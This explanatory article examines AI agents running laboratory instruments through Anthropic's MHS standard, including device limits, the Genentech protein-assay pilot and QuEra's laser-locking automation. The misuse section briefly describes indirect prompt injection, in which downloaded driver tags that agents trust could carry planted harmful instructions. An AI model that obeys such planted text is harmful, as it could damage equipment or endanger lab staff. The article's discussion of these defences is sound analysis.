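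An agent may also have helped to choose the limit. In MHS, the agent can interview the user and fill in the tags, and in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* the user and the agent define the permitted ranges together. This is probably fine when a person checks the result. If the agent that will run the experiment also makes the final decision on the limits, the driver is enforcing the agent's own judgment.

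*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a much stricter arrangement for a chemistry robot. Before a run on real hardware, a technician logs in at the robot's own computer, compares the requested list of vials with those in the machine and confirms the setup under their own name. Nobody can do this remotely, and an agent cannot reach the confirmation window over a network. Until staff change one setting, the system runs only simulations. This process takes time, but it makes clear who confirmed each setup.

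Other systems require approval while the agent works. In the laboratory version of instrMCP, a program that connects coding agents to instruments, an experimenter has to approve each of the agent's write commands. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) also describes how instrMCP sorts tools into safe, unsafe and dangerous, so that a laboratory can choose which classes to offer. Approving each write works better when someone is at the bench than during an overnight run. QuEra's agent sometimes waited all night for permission because nobody was there to give it. A person who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands may also stop reading them.

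Where a machine could injure someone, older rules already apply. *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), from IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, explains how to apply EN ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. The standard grades these parts by how reliably they work. A limit that a technician dictated to a chatbot and that runs on an ordinary office computer would probably not get a high grade. Labs should therefore use a fence or a wired interlock to protect people, though such a limit could protect samples and equipment. Anthropic's announcement does not say who is responsible if a declared limit is wrong.

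### Misuse and the promised safeguards

Device limits offer little protection against a person who wants to do harm. A liquid handler's driver processes volumes and positions, so moving 50 microlitres from one well to another is the same command whether the wells contain dye or something dangerous. The owner of a device can also change its limits, and could do so easily once the software is open source.

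Checking an experiment's purpose would require knowing what is in the tubes. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* includes chemical rules that reject combinations of reagents likely to react dangerously. Such rules could prevent accidents and make some misuse harder, but they depend on the tubes being labeled truthfully.

Outsiders are a separate concern, because discovery makes instruments easy for agents to find and presumably helps an intruder on the same network too. Du and colleagues recommend that remote services check who is calling and what that caller may do, and that an agent's environment have network access only to approved services. An attacker might not need to send a command. Zhu and Cai warn that indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in material an agent will read, can redirect an agent's use of a computer. Agents also read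 MHS tags and are supposed to trust them, so a driver downloaded from a stranger could carry harmful instructions alongside facts such as the weight of an arm. Driver-enforced bounds would limit the damage, unless the stranger also wrote the bounds.

For now, Anthropic's main published safeguard against misuse of MHS is controlling who joins the preview. The company can also restrict what Claude does and who can use it. Neither measure will cover everyone after the open release, because MHS is meant to work with any company's model.

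Anthropic has promised to build more safety evaluations with its launch partners. It is also developing a "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its safeguards policy and its enforcement against misuse. The announcement gives no contents or date for the roadmap, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the roadmap or the evaluations since.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* suggests that useful evaluations would cover rejected commands, conflicting actions, outdated state and revoked access, and report the number of attempts for each. On a bench like Carnegie Mellon's, testers could request temperatures just above the limit, send the arm and the gantry to the same place from two programs, freeze a position reading while the machine moves, and withdraw an agent's permission halfway through a run. They could do much of this in simulation or with the motors switched off, which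 would let them repeat each test a hundred times without using a new plate each time.

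## What does an operator know that the description leaves out?

A liquid handler can stay within every limit its driver enforces and still make a protein sample foam. This happened when Genentech tested MHS as a proof of concept for automating the BCA protein assay. Claude could operate the liquid handler, robotic arm and plate reader, but it lacked knowledge of how a protein solution behaves when a robot keeps stirring it.

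### Why the assay depends on careful pipetting

In the BCA assay, protein in an alkaline solution changes copper ions from Cu²⁺ to Cu⁺, and each Cu⁺ ion then binds two molecules of bicinchoninic acid (BCA), as Opentrons, a maker of pipetting robots, explains. The purple product absorbs light at 562 nanometres, so the plate reader measures more absorption in wells with more protein.

To convert that darkness into a concentration, the laboratory puts known amounts of bovine serum albumin (BSA), a protein from cow's blood, in some wells. It plots their readings as a standard curve and uses the curve to find the concentrations of the unknown samples. A pipetting error in the BSA wells affects every result. If those wells each received a fifth less protein than intended, every correctly pipetted sample would appear to contain 25% more protein than it does.

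BSA solutions are also harder to pipette than water. In many liquid handlers, a plunger moves a cushion of air, which draws the liquid into the tip. A thick liquid lags behind the plunger. If the tip leaves the well before the liquid has caught up, it carries too little and may take in air.

### Choosing the flow rates

Genentech asked Claude to find the pipetting rates for water and BSA that would bring a robot's transfers as close as possible to an expert's on the same plate. According to noze, Claude arrived at about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for BSA.

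The root-mean-square error, which measures difference from the standard and gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for BSA. noze gives no unit for either figure, so it is hard to say how good the transfers were, but the error for BSA was about eleven times as large.

Genentech's automation experts confirmed that both rates were reasonable for that setup, but they did not say that the rates were the best possible or that the robot had matched the expert. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect liquid.

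### How a retry made more bubbles

Protein solutions foam when agitated because protein molecules gather at the surface of each bubble and help keep it from bursting. A liquid handler commonly finds a liquid's surface by sensing a change in pressure or electrical capacitance as the tip comes down. Foam can trigger that sensor too early, so the tip stops too high and draws up air. At Genentech, bubbles distorted the volumes, interfered with the level sensors and corrupted the final optical reading.

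When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings. This stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles, which made another error more likely. Buntz writes that Claude had mistaken the errors for software failures.

Retrying is a good habit in software, where a web server that fails to answer will often answer a second later and the failed request rarely changes anything. But a failed attempt in a well changes the sample. Claude had also just recovered from failed tip pickups, for which retrying is a normal fix. An error from a level sensor reaches the agent as text from a program, much as a bug would, and the text may not mention foam.

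The researchers told Claude that bubbles were the cause. They instructed it to move to a clean well and use fewer mixing cycles, in which the pipette stirs the liquid by drawing it up and pushing it out. Claude followed these instructions for the rest of the run.

Claude at least knew that something had gone wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, compared three faults that produced an error message with one that did not. The agents detected the first three at nearly identical rates, although each needed a different remedy, and detected the silent fault 32 percentage points less often. A small bubble could easily be a silent fault, because it might reduce the volume slightly without disturbing the level sensor. The assay would then return the wrong concentration.

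A camera could help, as it did when Tetsuwan's system spotted bubbles in a tube of reagents. But bubbles are also hard to detect with a camera. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitor for pipetting robots, lists them among the purely physical events that can spoil a correct protocol. It notes that an earlier vision system could recognise tips and liquid volumes in real time but not air bubbles.

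### What belongs in a driver tag?

Some of what Claude needed to know concerned the liquid handler, and some concerned BSA. The flow rate depended on both.

| What Claude needed to know | Subject | Sensible place for it |
|---|---|---|
| Foam can give the level sensor a false reading | The instrument | A tag in the driver |
| BSA solutions foam when stirred | The material | The protocol, or notes on the reagent |
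| BSA needs about 10 microlitres per second on this setup | The instrument and the material together | A table of settings for each liquid |
| After a bubble error, move to a clean well and mix less | The procedure | A skill, meaning saved instructions that an agent can reuse |

The warning about the sensor suits a tag because it applies to any liquid that foams, and every agent that uses the machine should know it. The warning might have been enough to make Claude suspect bubbles. A note that BSA foams could also go in a tag, but it would be in the wrong place, because BSA foams in every liquid handler and an agent using a different one would never see the note.

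Manufacturers already write down a good deal about how their machines handle particular materials. Opentrons' *liquid class definitions* store separate settings for watery, viscous and volatile liquids, which also vary with the pipette, the tip and the volume. With one combination of pipette and tip, the robot draws up 5 microlitres of a volatile liquid at 7 microlitres per second, 50 microlitres at 50 per second, and 200 microlitres at 200 per second. The software interpolates for volumes in between, so it would draw up 100 microlitres at 100 per second. A conventional program can use these settings without a language model. But the definition for watery liquids is based on deionized water, so a laboratory whose sample behaves differently still has to tune the settings, as Genentech did.

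General advice can also be wrong for a particular liquid. Agilent's *Assay development guidelines* recommend more mixing cycles for viscous liquids, with the number found by experiment, while Genentech's researchers wanted fewer for BSA. Both are sensible, because viscous liquids mix slowly and protein solutions foam, but an agent that had followed the manual closely could have made the foam worse. Agilent does warn of bubbles in one case, when the pipette tries to mix more liquid than the well still contains. Software that tracks volumes could prevent that without any information about protein.

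### Can such knowledge be written down in advance?

Anthropic says tags can hold tacit knowledge. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi began from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but usually cannot explain how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi worked out the rule that cyclists unknowingly follow to stay upright. The rule relates the sharpness of each turn to the bicycle's speed and lean, but learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

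By this measure, little of what goes into a tag is tacit. Someone can look up the weight of a robotic arm, and even the lesson about bubbles took the researchers only a sentence or two to write once they saw the problem. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later distinguished knowledge that people could put into words but haven't from knowledge that depends on a trained body or on belonging to a community. The lesson about bubbles was the first kind, because people could have told Claude about it but hadn't yet.

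This knowledge can therefore be written down, but it is hard to do so before it is needed. Liquids can foam, evaporate, clot, settle or stick to plastic. A laboratory with ten such behaviours, five instruments and eight steps in a protocol would have 400 combinations to check. Most would never matter, and nobody would want to write or read the full list. Experienced operators look at the well, see foam and stop, without going through such a list. Recognising a bad well at a glance is closer to Polanyi's example of the face, and a written warning doesn't replace it.

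Genentech's flow-rate task avoided this difficulty. The expert may not have been able to explain every adjustment that makes a good transfer of BSA, but Claude needed only a good transfer to compare with its own. This kind of comparison works when a laboratory can measure the result of a skill. It would be less useful for deciding whether a strange-looking sample is still worth testing.

### From a correction to a reusable skill

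A language model doesn't permanently learn from a correction during a run. The researchers' explanation was part of the text Claude was working from, and a new session would start without it, so Genentech saved the lesson in what noze calls "reusable liquid handling skills". A Claude skill is generally a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent opens when a task seems to need it.

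An invented skill for this case might read:

Protein solutions, such as BSA, foam when stirred. If the level sensor reports an error in one of these solutions, an operator knows to suspect bubbles. The operator would move to a clean well rather than retry in the same one, reduce the number of mixing cycles, and mark the first well so that nobody uses its reading.

Another laboratory could use all of this with a different liquid handler, but it could not safely copy the rate of 10 microlitres per second. That figure should stay with the settings for Genentech's own machine.

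A skill helps only if an agent recognises that it applies and then follows it, whereas QuEra's laser-recovery script runs without a model. An agent can also use a skill when it doesn't apply. For example, the level sensor might report an error because the well is empty, and an agent that assumed bubbles were the cause would move on without finding out why nothing had been dispensed.

A laboratory could turn part of what an operator knows into a fixed rule. After a liquid-level error in a protein solution, the control software could block a second attempt in the same well until a person or a camera had checked it for foam. This rule would also block some harmless retries.

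### How well do models reason about laboratory work?

One pilot can't show how common such mistakes are. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks from 96 published protocols. The questions came from differences between each protocol and a version that a scientist had adapted during real work. At least two reviewers, all with a PhD and three or more years of laboratory experience, checked each task. The models could search the internet, and another language model marked their answers against a weighted list of points.

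Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even with the best of ten attempts at each task, Opus 5 missed about a quarter of the credit. The models did better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at tasks that needed tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would favour.

In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes LLM answers that seem sensible but miss how experiments behave. Some treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and others missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Singhal is president of Benchling, which sells laboratory software and offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI, so the company has an interest in publicising these failures.

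The scores probably understate how useful the models would be in an ordinary laboratory. The researchers chose difficult tasks, did not measure how human experts would score, and did not let the models ask questions. Newer models may also do better. But a good written answer doesn't prove that a model would cope with a real plate, which Sivakumar and colleagues did not test.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, a Google paper, describes a test with real liquids in which an agent had to dilute four dyes repeatedly, halving the concentration at each step. The plate reader showed that each step had divided the concentration by only about 1.4 to 1.5 for three of the dyes, and by 1.6 to 1.8 for the blue one. Over ten steps, dividing by 1.45 instead of 2 would dilute a dye only about 41-fold rather than 1,024-fold.

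The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing, which was partly right. A human operator found the physical causes by watching video from the side of the plate. The agent had kept the default tip height, which put the tips at the bottom of the wells. Dense dye collected there, so 68 to 70% of it carried over at each step instead of half. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. The agent then raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed across the depth of the liquid, and the factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

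The same system handled geometry better. In another experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. A simulator rejected the plan because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the agent switched to seven. Software can catch this kind of mistake if somebody has recorded both lengths. The simulator also tracked volumes and positions, but it had not predicted that dye would collect at the bottom of a well.

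In that second experiment, the agent traced the causes of some problems itself, while the operator decided which limitations to accept and which to fix. The agent had a detailed record of what had happened to each well, which an agent with only an error message would not have.

*LabRobFail* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would test these abilities separately for chemistry robots. A model watches a video and has to detect a failure, find the frame where it began, classify it and work out a correction. On a comparable test for liquid handling, Claude's first response at Genentech would have earned credit for detecting the failure but not for identifying its cause or correcting it. QuEra reported a similar limit with its lasers. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware because it understood the equipment only through the programs that controlled it.

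Anthropic says more generally that Claude's "spatial and physical reasoning have limitations that still require expert oversight" because the model learns about the physical world from text and images. This need for oversight is hard to reconcile with the autonomous, round-the-clock experiments that the company also promotes, since an expert who would recognise foam may not be there at night. A laboratory could reduce the risk by having the agent set a plate aside after a second unexplained error, save the images and continue with the other plates until someone arrives.

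## Can an agent learn by experiment what nobody wrote down?

Claude's retries at Genentech made the foam worse, and the error messages didn't show why. An agent can learn more from its own attempts when each one returns a clear measurement and a failure does no lasting harm. The two clearest published examples of an agent learning by experiment through MHS involve lasers, which often meet both conditions.

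### Adjust, observe, save

While testing MHS, Anthropic observed Claude adjust a laser, look through a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeat the process. Claude then wrote a deterministic script that aligned the laser with a single command.

Anthropic gives few other details, but a simple invented case shows what such a script has to know. Suppose a mirror has two adjustment screws and the camera sees the beam as a spot. Ideally, one screw would move the spot sideways and the other would move it up and down, but real mounts often mix the two. For small turns *u* and *v* of the screws, the spot moves by

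Δ*x* = *au* + *bv*

Δ*y* = *cu* + *dv*

One test turn of each screw is enough to find all four constants. If the first screw moves the spot 10 pixels right and 2 up, and the second moves it 1 pixel left and 8 up, then *a* = 10, *b* = −1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 8. To move the spot 18 pixels right and 20 up, the script solves the two equations and gives each screw two turns. It then checks the camera and corrects any remaining error.

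No manual could list these constants, because they depend on where the laboratory put the mirror and the camera. If somebody moves the camera, the constants change, but the agent can measure the new ones with two more test turns.

### What it means to lock a laser

QuEra had to keep a laser at a precise frequency, which was a harder problem than alignment. Its quantum computers use laser light to control atoms, which respond properly only if the light has the right frequency. QuEra gives ±1 kilohertz as an illustrative tolerance. The light from its titanium-sapphire laser oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, so that tolerance is a few parts in a trillion. Changes in temperature, vibration and pressure push the laser off frequency all day.

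A lock is a feedback loop that keeps returning the laser to a reference frequency. The reference is often an optical cavity, which in its simplest form is a pair of facing mirrors. Light builds up between them only at certain frequencies, called resonances. Electronics compare the laser with a resonance and produce an error signal, which is zero when the two match. Liquid Instruments, which makes measuring equipment, explains that the signal's sign and size show which way and how far the laser has drifted. An automatic controller called a servo uses the signal to adjust the laser. QuEra's servo works in microseconds, so neither a language model nor the recovery script is in the loop.

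QuEra's laser has several controls because no single one can cover its whole range and also make the finest corrections. A birefringent filter selects the frequency coarsely, and an etalon, a small optical filter, narrows the selection. A piezo, which changes length slightly under a voltage, makes the fast final correction. The piezo moves smoothly, but the two filters make the laser favour particular frequencies, called modes.

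### A lock at the wrong frequency

A large enough disturbance makes the laser jump to another mode (a mode hop). Removing the disturbance doesn't bring it back, because the laser is also stable in the new mode and the piezo can't reach the old one. QuEra compares the laser to a ball that has rolled into the wrong dip on a see-saw and stays there after the see-saw is level again. To recover, an operator has to move the coarse control far enough to push the laser out of the wrong mode, then quickly ease off to catch it in the right one.

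The error signal may not reveal the mistake, because a cavity has many resonances and the signal is zero at each of them. In a simple cavity, neighbouring resonances are *c*/2*L* apart, where *c* is the speed of light and *L* is the distance between the mirrors. For mirrors 10 centimetres apart, that is 1.5 gigahertz. A laser locked to a neighbouring resonance would be off target by 1.5 million times QuEra's tolerance, but its error signal would still be zero.

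An absolute wavelength measurement identifies which resonance the laser is locked to. It can be much less precise than the lock, because it only has to distinguish neighboring resonances. QuEra's recovery script therefore checks both the cavity signal and the absolute wavelength.

### The script that people wrote

QuEra had automated recovery from common laser disturbances before it used MHS. Rarer, more severe disturbances needed an expert, who took 5 to 10 minutes and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

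A laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithms designer and a tester had also tried to automate these recoveries. According to noze, their script copied the steps a person takes at the bench. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. Even if every retry had the same chance of success, the average recovery would have taken more than four minutes, only slightly faster than a quick expert.

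Accounts differ on how long the script took to write. QuEra reports two to three weeks, both in a press release (2026) and in a longer article. noze, drawing on accounts the pilot laboratories wrote for Anthropic, reports several months. The specialists may have spread a few weeks of work over several months, but neither QuEra nor noze describes it that way. The difference affects any estimate of how much labour the agent saved.

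### Four roles and a live laser

QuEra then gave the problem to Claude, with a real laser on a dedicated testbed. As noze describes it, the work went round a loop of four roles, each performed by a fresh instance of Claude:

1. Propose a way to make recovery faster or more reliable.
2. Write the change into the script.
3. Run the script on the laser and log every step.
4. Read the log and decide what to change next.

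The loop ran hundreds of times overnight. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and succeeded in 96% of attempts.

noze doesn't explain why each role had a fresh instance. One likely benefit is that the instance reading the log had not proposed the idea it was judging. A fresh instance also starts with plenty of room in its input, though it knows nothing about earlier attempts except what the script, the log and its instructions contain. What the loop learned therefore had to be in writing by the end of each pass.

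QuEra writes that its engineers reviewed every step, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of unattended passes in a night. The engineers presumably set the limits beforehand and reviewed the logs afterwards.

### From a fixed sequence to a decision tree

noze attributes the improvement to a change in the script's structure. The old script went through the same steps in the same order regardless of what had happened to the laser. Claude turned it into a decision tree, which reads the instruments first and then chooses the steps. If the frequency has barely moved, for example, most of the controls would make no difference, so the script adjusts only one or two.

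QuEra hasn't published the tree. The table gives a simplified reconstruction, based on the company's description of the laser.

| Cavity signal | Absolute wavelength | Likely state | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | On target | Normal | None |
| Locked | Off target | Wrong mode | Move the coarse filter until the laser leaves the mode, ease back and lock again |
| Not locked | Near target | Brief disturbance, such as a blocked beam | Adjust one or two fine controls and lock again |
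| Not locked | Far from target | Large mode hop | Set the coarse filter, then the etalon, then the piezo, and lock again |

After each response, the script would read both instruments again before reporting success.

An expert would probably recognise every row. The hard part is the many cases within each row, such as all the neighbouring modes the laser can fall into. QuEra criticised the hand-written script for handling only the failures its authors had thought of. Claude's script is also a fixed program, so it has the same limitation in principle, but its list of failures came from hundreds of experiments as well as people's experience.

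### 700 induced faults and 43 natural ones

For the final test, QuEra ran the script without an agent and disturbed the laser 700 times, 100 times for each of seven classes of disturbance. The script received no information about which class had occurred. The company's examples include a blocked beam, mechanical vibration, electrical noise, and small and large frequency hops.

| Method | Success rate | Time |
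|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Not given | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Hand-written script | 58% | About 150 seconds per attempt |
| Claude's script during development | 96% | About 6 seconds |
| Claude's script in the final test | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds if the wavelength had not changed; about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults |

QuEra attributes all five misses to one condition of the test rig, which it doesn't identify, rather than to the control logic. The misses should still count, because a customer's machine can develop awkward conditions too. In each case, the script correctly did not report success, and the laser was back on target before the next trial.

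The script never reported a wrong-mode lock as a success in 700 trials, so the true rate of such false reports under similar disturbances is probably below about 0.4% (95% confidence). For an unattended machine, avoiding false reports matters more than the last fraction of a percent in the success rate, because the computer can stop if it detects that the laser is off target, but after a false report it would continue and produce bad results.

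According to noze, the final test used "the same randomised set of induced disturbances", apparently meaning the set used in development. If so, the test is weaker evidence about kinds of disturbance that the agent had never practised on. QuEra has some evidence from outside that set, because the testbed was in a working laboratory where people walked past. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser hopped modes 43 times without anyone inducing it, and the system recovered it every time. However, a mode hop was the kind of failure that QuEra wanted the script to fix.

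### Tuning twelve parameters at once

QuEra also asked Claude to improve the lock itself, so that it would drop less often and add less noise to the computer's operations. The quality of the lock depends on 12 feedback parameters, which noze identifies as PID parameters. A basic PID controller calculates its correction *u* from the error *e* like this:

*u* = *K*<sub>P</sub>*e* + *K*<sub>I</sub>∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>D</sub> d*e*/d*t*

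The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error that has built up, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Raising the *K* values makes the controller correct more strongly, but values that are too high make it overshoot, and the laser starts to oscillate. The best value for one parameter depends on the others. Trying every combination of ten values for each of 12 parameters would take a trillion tests, or about 32,000 years at one per second.

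QuEra reports roughly 12,500 evaluations. Claude first worked out which parameters mattered, then searched for good settings. A specialist tunes by eye in 15 to 30 minutes and may reduce noise in one band of frequencies while missing a problem in another. Claude recomputed the full noise spectrum, the amount of noise at each frequency, after every adjustment.

The new settings cut the residual frequency noise to a fifth of its earlier level and kept the laser locked throughout an unattended test of about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 drops per hour, the laser would have lost its lock about 30 times. For a long calculation, staying locked may matter more than recovering quickly, because even a ten-second interruption can spoil a result.

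### Was the gain fivefold or tenfold?

noze reports a larger gain from far fewer trials. In its account, a specialist's settings left a residual error of 15.7 millivolts, and Claude reduced this to 1.55. QuEra also reports a roughly tenfold gain, but for a later run at a second wavelength.

| | QuEra, first wavelength | QuEra, second wavelength | noze's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | About 12,500 evaluations | Not given | 363 experiments |
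| Duration | Not given | One unattended night | 16 unattended hours |
| Reduction in noise | Fivefold | About tenfold | About tenfold |
| Comparison with a specialist | Yes, on an independent instrument | Not mentioned | Yes, on a phase noise analyser |

The duration and the size of the gain suggest that noze is describing the second wavelength, but the comparison with a specialist matches the first. Both accounts could also describe the same run, because millivolts of error and frequency noise are different measures and one experiment could include dozens of evaluations. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

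### A resonance that the specialist missed

noze's tenfold figure is for the measure that Claude was optimising, which is a reason for caution. A servo can shrink its own error signal by making the laser follow noise in the detector, so the signal improves while the light gets worse. QuEra therefore checked the result with a separate instrument that the optimisation could not influence. According to noze, the specialist also retuned the same laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result, and the analyser measured both sets of parameters.

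The two were indistinguishable across almost all of the measured band. If the original settings were out of date, retuning by hand might have achieved much of the fivefold or tenfold gain.

The exception was a resonance near 220 kilohertz, where the manual settings made the laser noisier than it would have been with no lock at all. Claude's settings reduced this noise roughly a thousandfold. A measure of linewidth, the spread of the laser's frequency, fell from 58 to 21 kilohertz. (QuEra doesn't explain how this measure relates to its illustrative tolerance of ±1 kilohertz.)

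Delay is one common reason that feedback adds noise. *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering* (2025) explains that the time between sensing an error and correcting it limits the frequencies at which a loop can reduce noise. Noise at 220 kilohertz reverses direction every half cycle, or about 2.3 microseconds, so a correction that arrives that late adds to the noise instead of cancelling it. QuEra has not said whether delay caused its resonance.

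According to QuEra, the instruments people normally watch while tuning did not show the resonance. Claude's advantage may therefore have come mainly from scoring the whole spectrum. A specialist who could see the same spectrum, or a conventional optimisation program, might also have removed the resonance. QuEra's claim that the automated procedure "cannot overlook a defect" can be true only of defects its measurements can detect.

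Physicists in Colorado had a similar surprise with another laser. It seemed to be running correctly, but when they used strontium atoms to measure its noise, they found a spike (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). The spike appeared because a device that keeps the laser's reference cavity from vibrating was off by accident. More tuning might have hidden some of the noise, but the proper repair was to turn the device back on.

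### A second wavelength in one night

At the second wavelength, Claude found new operating parameters in one unattended night, and the resulting lock passed all of QuEra's acceptance tests. QuEra describes this as working "from scratch", but it also credits knowledge from the first campaign, including the calibrations, the safe operating limits and the maps of which parameters mattered, so Claude evidently already had the method and only had to find the new values.

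QuEra's article compares this night with the weeks needed to set up the pilot, which presumably included groundwork that nobody had to repeat. The press release compares the night with the weeks that manual commissioning normally takes. The second comparison is fairer, but QuEra hasn't published a timed example of manual commissioning.

### What people still had to do

QuEra's engineers set the scope of the work and decided what counted as proof. In doing so, they may have given Claude the most important fact about the laser, that it can look locked when it isn't. Nothing QuEra has published shows that Claude discovered this by itself. An agent that measured success only by the cavity signal could have run thousands of experiments and learned to reach the wrong mode reliably.

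Evgeny Ostroumov, who led the laser side of the project, more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't. Claude couldn't diagnose hardware faults, so in a case like Colorado's, a person would probably have had to find the device that was off, even if Claude had found the spike in the noise.

According to noze, the team accepted the nights lost while Claude waited for permission, saying that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". A laboratory could avoid some of these pauses by deciding each evening which kinds of action the agent may take without asking. On QuEra's testbed, these could include actions that lose the lock, since the system could restore it.

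The recovery script is a conventional program that engineers can read, test and keep under version control. At the time of the August announcement, it had run only on the testbed, and *Anthropic's Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls* (Gonzales, 2026) describes its use on live quantum processors as an aim. Tuning still needed the agent, and QuEra planned to turn tuning into a standalone tool next. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the pilot covered one subsystem and that QuEra gave no test results for the others it hopes to automate.

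### How much of this was due to MHS?

MHS gave Claude a way to command the laser equipment and read the results, and enforced the limits people had set. Claude supplied the ideas, the code and the interpretation of the logs. The testbed let Claude fail hundreds of times without interrupting a customer's calculation, and QuEra calls this "physical training ground" the pilot's biggest enabler.

The pilot is weak evidence that the device descriptions that distinguish MHS from earlier standards are useful. QuEra's article and press release mention neither tags nor a reference file. Claude may have started with a detailed description of the laser, or the engineers may have explained everything in ordinary instructions.

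Agents have also done similar work in projects whose accounts don't mention MHS. OpenAI describes a test in which its GPT-5.6 Sol model ran measurements on an uncalibrated chip with six qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The researcher Yankelevich had written skills that explained how to run and evaluate each experiment. The model chose the measurement parameters, operated the hardware and analysed the data. Cao, Zhang and colleagues built a system of language-model agents that plan, run and analyse experiments, using each result to guide the next. They report that it matched expert scientists at calibrating quantum hardware.

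These projects suggest that a capable model with a good way to measure success can learn a lot through other interfaces. They don't show whether MHS made QuEra's work faster or safer, because the hardware and tasks were different. QuEra has not reported a run without MHS. Its 700 disturbances would be a good test of the script from such a run. Running the same test on a script from an MHS run with the tags left blank would show whether the written description had helped.
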